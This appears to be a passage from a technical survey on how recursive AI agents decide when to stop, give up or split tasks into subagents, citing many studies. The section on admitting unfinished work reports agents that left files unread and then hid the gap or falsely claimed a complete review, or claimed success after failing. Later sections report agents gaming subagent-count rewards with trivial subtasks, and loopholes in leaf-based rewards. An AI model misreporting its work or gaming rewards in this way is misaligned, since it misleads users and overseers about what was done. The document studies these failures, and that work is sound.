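Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule, based on the model's provisional answers, with one fixed token budget for every question. The learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average, and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved 17 points more than the budget on school arithmetic but 14.3 points less on a broad multiple-choice test. They tuned each rule so that stopping early would turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of questions. Rules applied to a benchmark other than the one they were tuned on exceeded that limit in 18 of 44 cases. This is a serious problem for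 an agent that splits tasks, because its subtasks can differ a great deal.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten stopping methods on five fairly small models. For most methods, the main fault was stopping too early. On maths and science questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 82% right with full reasoning, 71–80% under three rules that use agreement, and 66% and 45% under two learned rules.

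More reasoning could also make answers worse. Once a model had reached a right answer, between 1% and 21% of its later answers were wrong, depending on the model and the test. Much of that may be chance variation, since a separate check found that the errors exceeded chance by only about 1.2 points on average. A rule that used the answer key to pick the shortest sufficient budget for each question scored 89%. Because it relied on the answer key and several tries at each question, the gap between 82% and 89% probably overstates what better stopping could achieve.

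### Repeated failure

An agent can also give up after a set number of failed attempts. Each failure makes it more likely that the subtask is beyond the agent. Suppose that half of all subtasks are impossible for it, and that each attempt at the other half has a 50% chance of success. The first attempt at a subtask then has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, 6% after three and 3% after four. If success is worth $100 and each attempt costs $5, the agent should give up after four failures.

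The calculation assumes that the agent notices its failures and that its attempts differ. An agent that repeats the same mistake four times has learned little about whether another approach would work.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents recognise when a run is going to fail. They recorded five models working on software bugs, search questions, a box-pushing puzzle and warehouse management. They then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn to estimate the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. In failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

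These late warnings were still useful. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error loss *L*. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility on the puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But when trained models were moved to a different task, they kept only 17–36% of their score for estimating budgets.

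### Admitting that work is unfinished

Agents that stop early often don't report it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The agent disclosed the gap in only 19.6% of these incomplete reviews. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user, by silence or by a false claim, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

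Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out false claims, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

Using subagents didn't make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but the models still didn't disclose the gap in 83–100% of the incomplete ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", so a false claim from low in the execution tree can reach the user unchecked.

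Agents were more honest in the 1,730 failed customer-service runs that Advani studied. They admitted failure or handed over to a human in 44% of the runs, claimed success in 36%, and were unclear in the rest. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Across models, the rate of false claims was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, and 45–48% in airline and retail tasks. Being checked may discourage false claims, but telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

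Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. OpenAI blamed a similar cause for false claims by its model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Requiring agents to report in a fixed format can cause runs to end before the work is done. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the software ended a run whenever the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs early, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%.

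A parent agent would do better to check what its subagent did. Smyth and colleagues identified the unread files from the record of tool calls, without a model's judgement. Ordinary software could attach a list of unread files to every summary a subagent returns.

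## When splitting a task makes success more likely

An agent that can't finish a subtask in one run may still be able to split it. Splitting can make the work easier to plan and keep each agent's context short, but it only helps if these gains outweigh what is lost in handoffs.

### Splitting to make planning cheaper

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people choose subgoals to reduce planning effort. Its example is someone who wants to post a letter after work but rarely walks from the office to the post office. They could plan the whole route at once, or plan one route to a familiar café and another from there to the post office. In the theory, both the steps walked and the time spent finding the route count against each part of the journey. A café slightly out of the way is therefore a good subgoal if it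 saves more searching than it adds walking.

*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on a small grid in which adding one subgoal roughly halved the search. A search that checks the nearest squares first visited 49 squares before it found the goal, but only 26 with a subgoal on the way. On an open grid, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the number of squares within reach, so two searches over half the distance check about half as many squares in total as one search over the full distance. A better search method, which estimates the remaining distance, went from 28 squares to 13.

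Subgoals don't help every planner. A program that wanders at random takes longer with a subgoal, because it could otherwise reach the goal without passing through that point. On one of the maps in the 2020 paper, no subgoal reduced the computation that the nearest-first search needed.

In the 2022 paper, Correa and colleagues calculated the value of each possible subgoal on 11,117 maps, covering every distinct way to connect eight locations. They then had 806 people find their way around 30 of these maps and name a location they would pass through on a given journey. Among the theories that derive subgoals from some purpose, the one based on how much computation planning takes matched people's choices best. A simple rule, choosing the location that lies on the largest number of shortest routes, matched them even better. People may use this rule in place of the full calculation because it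 takes less effort.

The link to what people did is weaker. When several shortest routes were available, people had taken one through the subgoal they named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected from choosing among those routes at random.

The same rule suggests where a coding agent could split the settings bug. Every saved setting passes through the request that the page sends to the server, so the agent can check that request and then search only the code before or after it. But the theory leaves out mistakes made while doing the work, and for a language model these may be the stronger reason to split.

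### Long contexts against lossy handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) considers a task made of *n* steps that must all succeed. One agent can do the whole chain, but its context grows with every step, which causes more errors. Alternatively, a series of fresh agents can each do part of the chain and pass a summary to the next.

The chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each step. Anchan and Sen turn this product into a sum by giving each step a penalty, equal to minus the natural logarithm of its chance of success. A step that succeeds 99% of the time has a penalty of 0.01, and one that succeeds half the time has a penalty of 0.69. In the simplest version of their theory, four quantities determine whether to split:

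- *λ* is the penalty that each token in the context adds to a step.
- *k* is the number of tokens that each step adds to the context.
- *s* is the number of tokens in a summary.
- *h* is the penalty for what one handoff loses.

Start with agents that do one step each. At step *t*, a single agent would have *k*(*t* − 1) tokens of earlier work in its context, while a fresh agent has only the *s* tokens of the summary. The single agent's extra penalty at that step is therefore *λ*(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Adding this up from step 2 to step *n*, and subtracting *h* for each of the *n* − 1 handoffs, gives

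advantage of splitting = (*n* − 1)(*λkn*/2 − *λs* − *h*).

Splitting makes success more likely when *n* is greater than 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*), the crossover depth. A single agent's context penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the penalty from handoffs grows only linearly. Under these assumptions, any long enough task is therefore more likely to succeed if it is split.

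Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300 tokens, *λ* is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while a single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. The crossover formula gives 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so splitting makes success more likely when the ledger has at least 22 transactions.

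A handoff after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent does *m* steps, the handoff penalty per step is about *h*/*m*, and the penalty from the agent's own growing context averages about *λkm*/2. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which on a long task gives

best *m* = √(2*h*/(*λk*)).

For the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002) = 4.47, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. Because of the square root, handoffs that cost four times as much would only double the best number. The formulas give these results for a ledger of 100 transactions:

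| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Penalty from handoffs | Penalty from steps | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

With larger pieces, splitting also starts to beat a single agent on shorter ledgers. On a ledger of eight transactions, two agents with four each have a total penalty of 0.122, compared with 0.128 for a single agent. The crossover at 22 transactions applies only when each agent does one transaction.

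In practice, error rates may level off in long contexts instead of rising in a straight line. If so, using a separate agent for each step may never prevent enough errors to offset the risk added by handoffs. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, one-step agents are less likely to succeed than a single agent at every task length checked. Two-step agents are more likely to succeed than the single agent on every task of 28 steps or more, because each handoff then shortens the context for two steps.

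### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen tested their theory with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Some transactions in their ledgers reversed an earlier payment or released money held earlier, but included only the identifier of that earlier transaction. The agent had to find the amount in its own context or in the previous agent's note.

They first measured how errors grew with context in the single-agent runs. The failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff penalty, they stopped other runs after 12 transactions and completed the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. They used these measurements to predict how often agents handling five transactions each would get a ledger right, with 100 ledgers at each length.

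| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures leave out percentage fees, which count as wrong whenever the balance was already wrong. Splitting also gave the correct final balance more often at every length (64% against 49%, 18% against 4%, and 10% against 0%).

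All the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the results. The split system's results are the better test of the theory, because the error curve behind the predictions came from the single-agent runs. The predicted crossover was 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so the experiment didn't test where splitting starts to help. The estimated handoff penalty was 0.036, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that these handoffs did any harm. The researchers also finalized their method of analysis only after the runs were complete.

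The comparison gave both systems the same token limit per step, but the notes did not count toward it. On 20 transactions, the split system wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent. On 100 transactions, the two wrote about the same amount, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing context at every step.

Whether splitting looks worthwhile can depend on what counts as a failure. In an earlier experiment with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers barely changed, from 5.5% to 6%, but the share of answers without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. Most of those answers had the right number elsewhere in the text. Someone who checked only the numbers would see no reason to split. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next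 to the question would fix much of the problem, which would be simpler than adding agents.

### The case for a single agent

Some researchers have proved that a single agent should do at least as well as a team. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that an agent writes its messages from the context it has. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

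*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent with the full context could also write the same messages to itself and then do whatever the receiving agent would have done. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher than the team's.

According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi prove a broader version. They show that a network of agents can never do better than one ideal decision-maker that sees the same evidence. The gap depends on how much the beliefs the network forms from its messages differ from those the full evidence supports. Anchan and Sen point out that the comparison assumes agents don't bring in new evidence of their own. It therefore doesn't cover a subagent that runs a test the single agent never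 ran.

Both theorems also assume that the single agent makes full use of everything in its context. In Anchan and Sen's formula, *λ* is then zero and the advantage of splitting is −(*n* − 1)*h*, which is never positive, so the formula supports the sceptics' conclusion in this case. Tran and Kiela themselves recognise that if a long or noisy context makes a model miss things, a team can do better than that model, though not better than an ideal reader of the same context. When they deliberately corrupted the context, the team overtook the single agent once the corruption was heavy.

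In their main experiment, they gave each system the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. A team that worked through the question in sequence averaged 37.6%, and one that worked on separate parts in parallel averaged 34.2%. With only 100 tokens, the sequential team averaged 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela consider that too few tokens for useful reasoning. The results are evidence against splitting such questions. But these tasks are short, so a single agent has little context to lose track of, and we can learn little from them about a coding job that fills the context window.

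The result was the opposite on a task with long inputs. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the agent had to process several investors' transactions hidden in long price tables. An expert divided the work by investor and used separate agents to extract the figures and do the calculations. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, and the split cost about 16% more than the baseline, which took several answers and kept the most common one. Six automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much. The expert's result is therefore weak evidence about agents that have to choose their own split. The older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6 with the expert's split. Anchan and Sen attribute this to the fact that a model that often fails on short steps will still fail after a split, and an agent may do better to ask a human about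 such steps.

### A million steps without an error

Splitting also makes it easier to repeat and compare small pieces of work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that takes this to an extreme. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

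Each MAKER agent makes one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returns the next move and the new position. The system makes separate calls to the model for this move until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, *v*.

Let *p* be the chance that a single vote on a step is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

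1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*v*).

If *p* is 0.99, a small increase in the lead makes a great difference over a million steps:

| Required lead *v* | Chance that the vote on a step is wrong | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a hundred times as long would need a lead of five rather than four to keep a 90% chance of success.

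The size of the pieces matters far more. Suppose each agent does *m* steps before the system compares answers. If generating one step costs one unit, the expected cost of an *n*-step task is about

*nv* / (*p*^(*m* − 1) × (2*p* − 1)).

The compute required therefore grows in proportion to *p*^(−*m*). With *p* at 0.99, a million steps and a target of 90% for the whole task, voting on single steps requires a lead of four and about 4.1 million units of compute. Voting on pieces of 1,000 steps requires a lead of only two, because there are fewer votes to win, but takes about 47 billion units, roughly 11,500 times as much. An agent gets all 1,000 steps right only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would have to generate a huge number of attempts before enough of them matched.

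This law is consistent with the ledger result of four or five transactions per agent, because the ledger agents don't vote and their handoffs lose information. In the Towers of Hanoi, a handoff contains the exact position of every disk, so *h* can be close to zero. It has to be that low because, over a million handoffs, even an *h* of 0.00001 would limit the chance of success to about 0.005%.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. They discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. MAKER solved the puzzle without an error.

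It did so under very favourable conditions. The researchers divided the task into steps and supplied a strategy that determined every move, because they wanted to test whether agents could carry out instructions reliably. A coding agent with the settings bug doesn't know in advance how many steps the repair will take or what they are. Voting also requires the system to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle but hard for two correct repairs written differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether answers are equivalent, but that model would make errors too.

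### Votes that share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes from one model can share a mistake, just as its repeated answers can.

Anchan and Sen give a simple example in which a model gets a step wrong 5.5% of the time and, in 12% of cases, a shared cause makes every vote the same, whether right or wrong. At least 0.12 × 5.5%, or about 0.7%, of the results will then be wrong however many votes the system collects. With other patterns of shared error but the same correlation between votes, this floor could be as high as 3.1%. Extra votes would be worth collecting only while they bring the error rate closer to the floor. After that, a single agent might make better use of the same tokens by thinking for longer.

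Voting can make a mistake more likely. Suppose that on one unusual step the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the wrong one wins about 84% of the time, and one such step can make a million-step run fail.

Meyerson and colleagues found some signs of shared errors. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1 mini attempted 10,000 random steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, more steps had two wrong first votes than chance would explain, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding these answers removed some of the excess, but one step still took 18 votes to settle. In two of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

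The researchers suggest rewording the question between votes. Using different models might also help, if they don't share the same weaknesses. Neither would fix an error in the instructions that every voter receives. If a parent agent tells its subagents to search the wrong part of the code, they can all follow the instruction correctly and agree on a useless result.

### When more pieces stop helping

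Even without handoffs between agents, a task can have too many steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among *N* possible answers. They argue that the error rate grows in proportion to *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. If a model instead reaches the answer through *n* smaller choices, each among *m* options, then *m*^*n* = *N* and the total error is proportional to *n* × *m*^(2/*d*).

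If *d* = 4, the error grows with the square root of the number of options. A single choice among 10,000 answers has a relative error of 100. Two choices among 100 options have a total error of 20, and four choices among 10 have 12.6. But with about 13 choices between two options, the total rises again to 19. The best number of options per choice is *e*^(*d*/2), which is 7.4 here. If there are only 16 possible answers, one choice has an error of 4 and four two-way choices have a total of 5.7, so this split makes the result worse.

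The same threshold applies when a model adds steps that the task doesn't need. These steps add error if each choice already has fewer than *e*^(*d*/2) options. With more options, extra steps reduce error until the total reaches about (2/*d*) ln *N* steps, which is between four and five in the example with 10,000 answers.

Small models trained on artificial tasks behaved as the theory predicted. Nadgir and colleagues also prompted two larger models to reason at different lengths on school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Errors were usually lowest at a medium length, but there was no clear best length for the hardest competition problems. The researchers chose the grouping of competition problems that gave the clearest pattern, and they accept that these results don't prove a best length exists. The theory concerns steps in one model's reasoning. A penalty for each handoff would reduce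 the best number of pieces.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested different ways of splitting the same job. The agents had to decide how value-added tax applied to 40 invented sales, most of them across borders. Each sale required five decisions: the type of product, which country's rules applied, the rate, any exemption, and whether the customer rather than the supplier had to account for the tax. The number of agents varied, while the tools and checks stayed the same. Each arrangement ran five times on every sale.

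| Agents | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 11,317 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 14,590 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 83% | 13,591 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 77% | 15,845 | 18.4 |

Errors began at different steps when the work was divided among more agents. With one agent, 23 of the 56 wrong results first went wrong at the choice of country. With five agents, only 6 of 46 did, but 39 first went wrong at the final decision, where one agent had to combine the others' results.

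The pattern fits the idea that a moderate split works best, but the study is too small to confirm it. Before seeing the results, Santos had decided that confirmation would require two or three agents to do clearly better than both one and five. They beat five agents by 6 points, but the intervals included zero. Extra tokens could also explain some of the gain. A separate single agent, given a longer prompt and a token budget close to the two-agent system's, scored 76.5%. This was 6.5 points below the two-agent system, but that interval also included zero.

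Santos also introduced faults on purpose. When the software forced the one-agent arrangement to time out and start again, its accuracy rose to 88%, higher than any arrangement had achieved without faults, but it used almost three times as many tokens as it had without the fault. Replacing one intermediate result with a false but plausible record lowered accuracy in every arrangement, and lowered it most where the work was most finely divided.

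## How recursive agents decide whether to split again

To calculate whether splitting a task will help, an agent needs to know its error rate, how much harm a handoff does and how many steps remain. An agent that has just received a subtask usually knows none of these. Recursive agents, whose subagents can start subagents of their own, therefore use simpler rules.

### A depth limit

The simplest rule allows splitting only down to a fixed level. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes a system for reading very long documents, which by default has a limit of three levels. The limit stops the tree of agents from growing forever, but the tree can still get large. If every agent above the last level starts four subagents, a tree with three levels below the root has 85 agents, and one with six has 5,461.

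A depth limit doesn't adapt to the task. Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents with a limit of six levels but allowed twelve in testing, and on hard problems the agents went up to ten levels deep. A limit of six would have stopped that deeper splitting. A depth limit also can't make an agent split when it should. In a few of Lumer and Paul's runs, mostly on longer documents, the parent agent answered without starting any subagents, so it lost the benefit of having each entry read separately.

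### Try first, split after a failure

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rule that splits a task only after the agent fails at it, so harder tasks are split further. The agent first tries the whole task and ends with "task completed" or "task failed". If it failed, a planner writes a short plan, typically of three to five subtasks, and the agent repeats the procedure on each one. The planner joins the subtasks with AND if all of them must succeed, or with OR if one is enough. To put a clean mug on a desk, for example, the agent may have to find a mug on the countertop OR in the cabinet. It searches the cabinet only if the countertop had none. Splitting stops at a maximum depth.

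With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 71.6% of a set of simulated household tasks. A single agent completed 43.3%, or 47.8% when given three attempts, so retries alone don't explain the gain. On crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, ADaPT succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 27% for a plan fixed in advance.

Under this rule, the agent also pays for direct attempts that fail. Suppose a direct attempt costs $2, splitting costs $6 including the subagents' work and always succeeds, and the agent can do 60% of its subtasks directly. Trying first then costs an average of $2 + 0.4 × $6 = $4.40 per subtask, compared with $6 for always splitting. At these prices, trying first is cheaper whenever the direct attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of success.

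This assumes that the agent recognises its failures. Prasad and colleagues found that their agent's verdicts on its own work closely matched the official scores, but their tasks were short text games. If an agent claimed success after 36% of its failures, like the customer-service agents that Advani studied, it would wrongly report about 14 of every 100 subtasks in the example to the parent as finished and never split them.

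A failed attempt can also do damage. An agent that tries to craft an item may use up ingredients it needs later, and a coding agent may leave half-edited files for its subagents to fix.

### Labelling a piece before trying it

An agent can avoid failed attempts by first labeling each subtask as atomic, meaning the agent can do it directly, or divisible, meaning the agent should split it. In the example above, perfect labels would lower the average cost from $4.40 to $3.60, because the agent would no longer spend $2 attempting each of the 40% of subtasks that it can't do directly.

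Real labels are less useful because the agent wastes $4 each time it splits a subtask it could have done directly. If it split more than a third of such subtasks, labelling would cost more than trying first, even if the labels were free and all the others were correct.

The difficulty of a piece is often hard to predict. Prasad and colleagues point out that the instruction "find a mug" is the same whether the mug is in the first place the agent looks or somewhere obscure. Whether a piece is atomic also depends on the model and its tools, so a label that is right for one agent may be wrong for another.

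### Splitting until the tools fit

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaReD*, base the label on the tools available. Their system arranges a large collection of tools in a tree, from broad functions such as shopping down to single operations. For each piece of work, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It searches the tool tree for functions relevant to the piece.
2. If the available tools can't do the job, it returns "insufficient", which is a form of giving up.
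3. If the piece is simple enough to do with a short series of tool calls, it looks up the exact instructions for those tools and runs them.
4. Otherwise it splits the piece into at least two ordered subtasks and repeats the procedure on each.

When a subtask fails, its parent can repair the plan or stop. Each subtask receives only the values it needs from earlier ones.

Mao and colleagues tested TaReD with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications with 457 tools. TaReD completed 69.3% of the tasks, compared with 51.3% for a single agent and 46.7% for ADaPT. The comparison doesn't isolate the splitting rule, because the other methods had to work with a set of tools chosen at the start. When the researchers gave TaReD a fixed set too, it completed 51.3%, the same as the single agent, so the recursion helped only when the agent could look for tools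 as it went.

The rule suits work where each tool does one specific thing. A coding agent can do almost anything by editing files and running commands, so a suitable tool exists for nearly every piece, however large. The agent then has to judge what counts as a short series of calls, which requires the same forecast as before.

### Choosing a method by type of task

An agent can also choose *how* to split. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model read the question and pick one of six methods, from answering directly to drawing up a plan whose independent parts can run in parallel. The model then rates its confidence in the result. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, switching at most three times.

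With GPT-4o-mini on small programming problems, choosing the starting method by task type, with a confidence check, scored 88.6% and used an average of 846 tokens. Starting with a random method scored 87.2% but used 2,782 tokens, so choosing by task type reduced token use much more than it improved accuracy. Leaving out the confidence check lowered the score to 86.0% and token use to 753. The system chose once per question and was not tested on the subtasks of a longer job.

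Choosing a planning method separately for each task may add little accuracy. Oota and colleagues ran each of their four planning methods on every task and picked the best one for each task with hindsight. This beat the best single method by 3 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, but it also gave them four attempts per task to choose from. When they gave the best single method three retries on three of the four benchmarks, the difference shrank to between −2.5 and +2.7 points. If a test can identify a successful attempt, repeating one good method may work as well as choosing perfectly among four.

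### Learning when to split

In all these systems, people write the rule and the model applies it. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), the method of Gandhi and colleagues, trains the model to make the choice itself. The same model runs at every node of the execution tree, and each node receives its own reward:

reward = *s* + *λ* × (average *s* of the subagents it started)

Here *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent did its own task, and *λ* sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. An agent that starts no subagents gets no bonus. If *λ* is 0.4, an agent that succeeds along with three of its four subagents earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the agent fails with the same subagent results, it earns 0.3.

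For each training task, the researchers ran eight separate trees. They compared each node's reward with the average root reward in the other seven trees, then made the choices that led to rewards above that average more likely. They also gave each level of the tree equal total weight, since the many agents at lower levels would otherwise dominate the training. In a shorter experiment on crafting tasks, agents trained with both separate rewards for each node and equal weighting of levels succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% when subagents received the root's reward, 75% without the weighting, and 61% with neither.

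The researchers used three benchmarks. The first was a crafting game with invented recipes, where an item may require several levels of intermediate items. They trained only on medium tasks, with four to six levels, and tested on hard ones, with seven to nine. The second, Oolong-Real, consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The third, DeepDive, contains research questions that need a chain of web searches. A program checked the crafting subtasks, and GPT-5-mini judged the subtasks in the other two benchmarks.

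| Benchmark | Score, single agent | Score, recursive | Steps, single agent | Steps, recursive | Seconds, single agent | Seconds, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting, ample context | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 180 | 73 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7 | 62 | 13 | 175 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 5 | 121 | 13 | 233 |

The steps and times cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded or, for Oolong-Real, both scored above zero. "Ample" means a context window of 256,000 tokens, which was enough for every crafting task. With only 8,000 tokens, the recursive agent solved 88% of the hard tasks and the single agent solved none.

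The crafting result is strong evidence that training a model to split tasks can do more than give it extra attempts. With 25 attempts at each hard task, the single agent succeeded at least once on only 48% of the tasks and used about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. The recursive agent also finished sooner, because 84% of its subagents ran in parallel with others.

On DeepDive, each search depends on the one before, and only 1.6% of subagents ran in parallel. The recursive agent took 121 steps, compared with 5 for the single agent, and used 28 times as many tokens. Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare the recursive agent with repeated attempts on this benchmark, so the extra computation alone could account for some of the gain from 24% to 40%.

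The recursive agent split questions to an average depth of 2.9 levels, even though a single agent could answer them in about five steps. It had not learned to leave easy work whole. The reward helps explain this, because it did not penalize the use of more steps or tokens. Training also limited each recursive agent to 25 steps, while the single agent could take 100, so the recursive agent had to split any job that needed more than 25. On the questions that only the recursive agent solved, it split to four levels, the most the researchers allowed, so it may have stopped there because of the limit rather than its own judgement.

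### When the reward pays for needless subtasks

Gandhi and colleagues tested a bonus that depends on the *number* of subagents that succeed. The agents learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. The number of subagents and the time per training step rose out of control, and after 40 steps the success rate on the actual tasks collapsed. Training stayed stable with the success rate as the bonus.

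With *λ* at 0.4, an agent that finishes its task alone gets a reward of 1. An agent that fails its task but starts ten trivial subagents that all succeed gets 4 under the count bonus. Under the rate bonus it gets 0.4, however many subagents it starts.

The rate bonus removes the incentive to start a second trivial subagent, but not the first. An agent that could succeed alone gets a reward of 1.4 instead of 1 if it also hands out one easy subtask. Setting *λ* to zero avoids this, as the researchers did in their main crafting and DeepDive experiments. They used the bonus on Oolong-Real, where the untrained model needed an incentive to delegate. Even without a bonus, the crafting game's instructions favored delegation by telling the recursive agent that it was "highly recommended".

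### Judging subtasks that have no answer key

RAO needs a score for every subtask, including ones the agent has just invented. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train the agent to provide that score. Before a subagent starts, its parent writes a list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The parent can't change the list afterwards, so it can't fit the criteria to whatever the subagent produces.

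For the tracing subtask in the settings bug, the criteria and their weights might be naming the faulty function (0.5), showing the request that fails (0.3) and listing the files searched (0.2). When the subagent finishes, a separate run of the same model scores each criterion from 0 to 1. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 would give a total of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. A subagent that didn't complete its subtask gets zero.

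A model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to write easy ones. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues train the model to write criteria in a separate step, using outcomes that a program or an outside model has checked. They run the same subtask several times and penalise the criteria unless successful attempts score higher than failed ones by a set margin. If the margin is 0.2, a success that scores 0.7 and a failure that scores 0.6 bring a penalty of 0.1. The method still depends on outside checks, but it uses fewer of them than RAO. On a benchmark of text-based worlds where several agents must coordinate, training took about 36,000 calls to an outside judge, compared with 148,000 for RAO.

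If the whole task succeeds, each delegation also receives a reward for the split, equal to the fraction of the tree's leaves below it. In the settings-bug tree, two of the four leaves are below tracing, so its reward is 0.5.

| Training method | Crafting | Text worlds |
|---|---|---|
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Self-written criteria, untrained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Self-written criteria, trained | 74.8% | 60.3% |
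| Trained criteria and the reward for leaves | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Training the criteria produced most of the improvement on the text worlds. The evidence that the leaf reward helps is weaker, because the reward made no real difference on crafting and its 4.8-point gain on the text worlds is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs (3.5 points). All the results come from one small model on two artificial benchmarks.

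The leaf reward has a loophole like the one in the count bonus. If the tracing agent used six subagents instead of two, tracing would have six of the eight leaves and earn 0.75. A parent that passed its entire task to a single subagent would earn the full reward of 1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that counting all leaves equally is crude, but don't report whether their agents exploited the loophole.

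### What guarantees that the recursion ends

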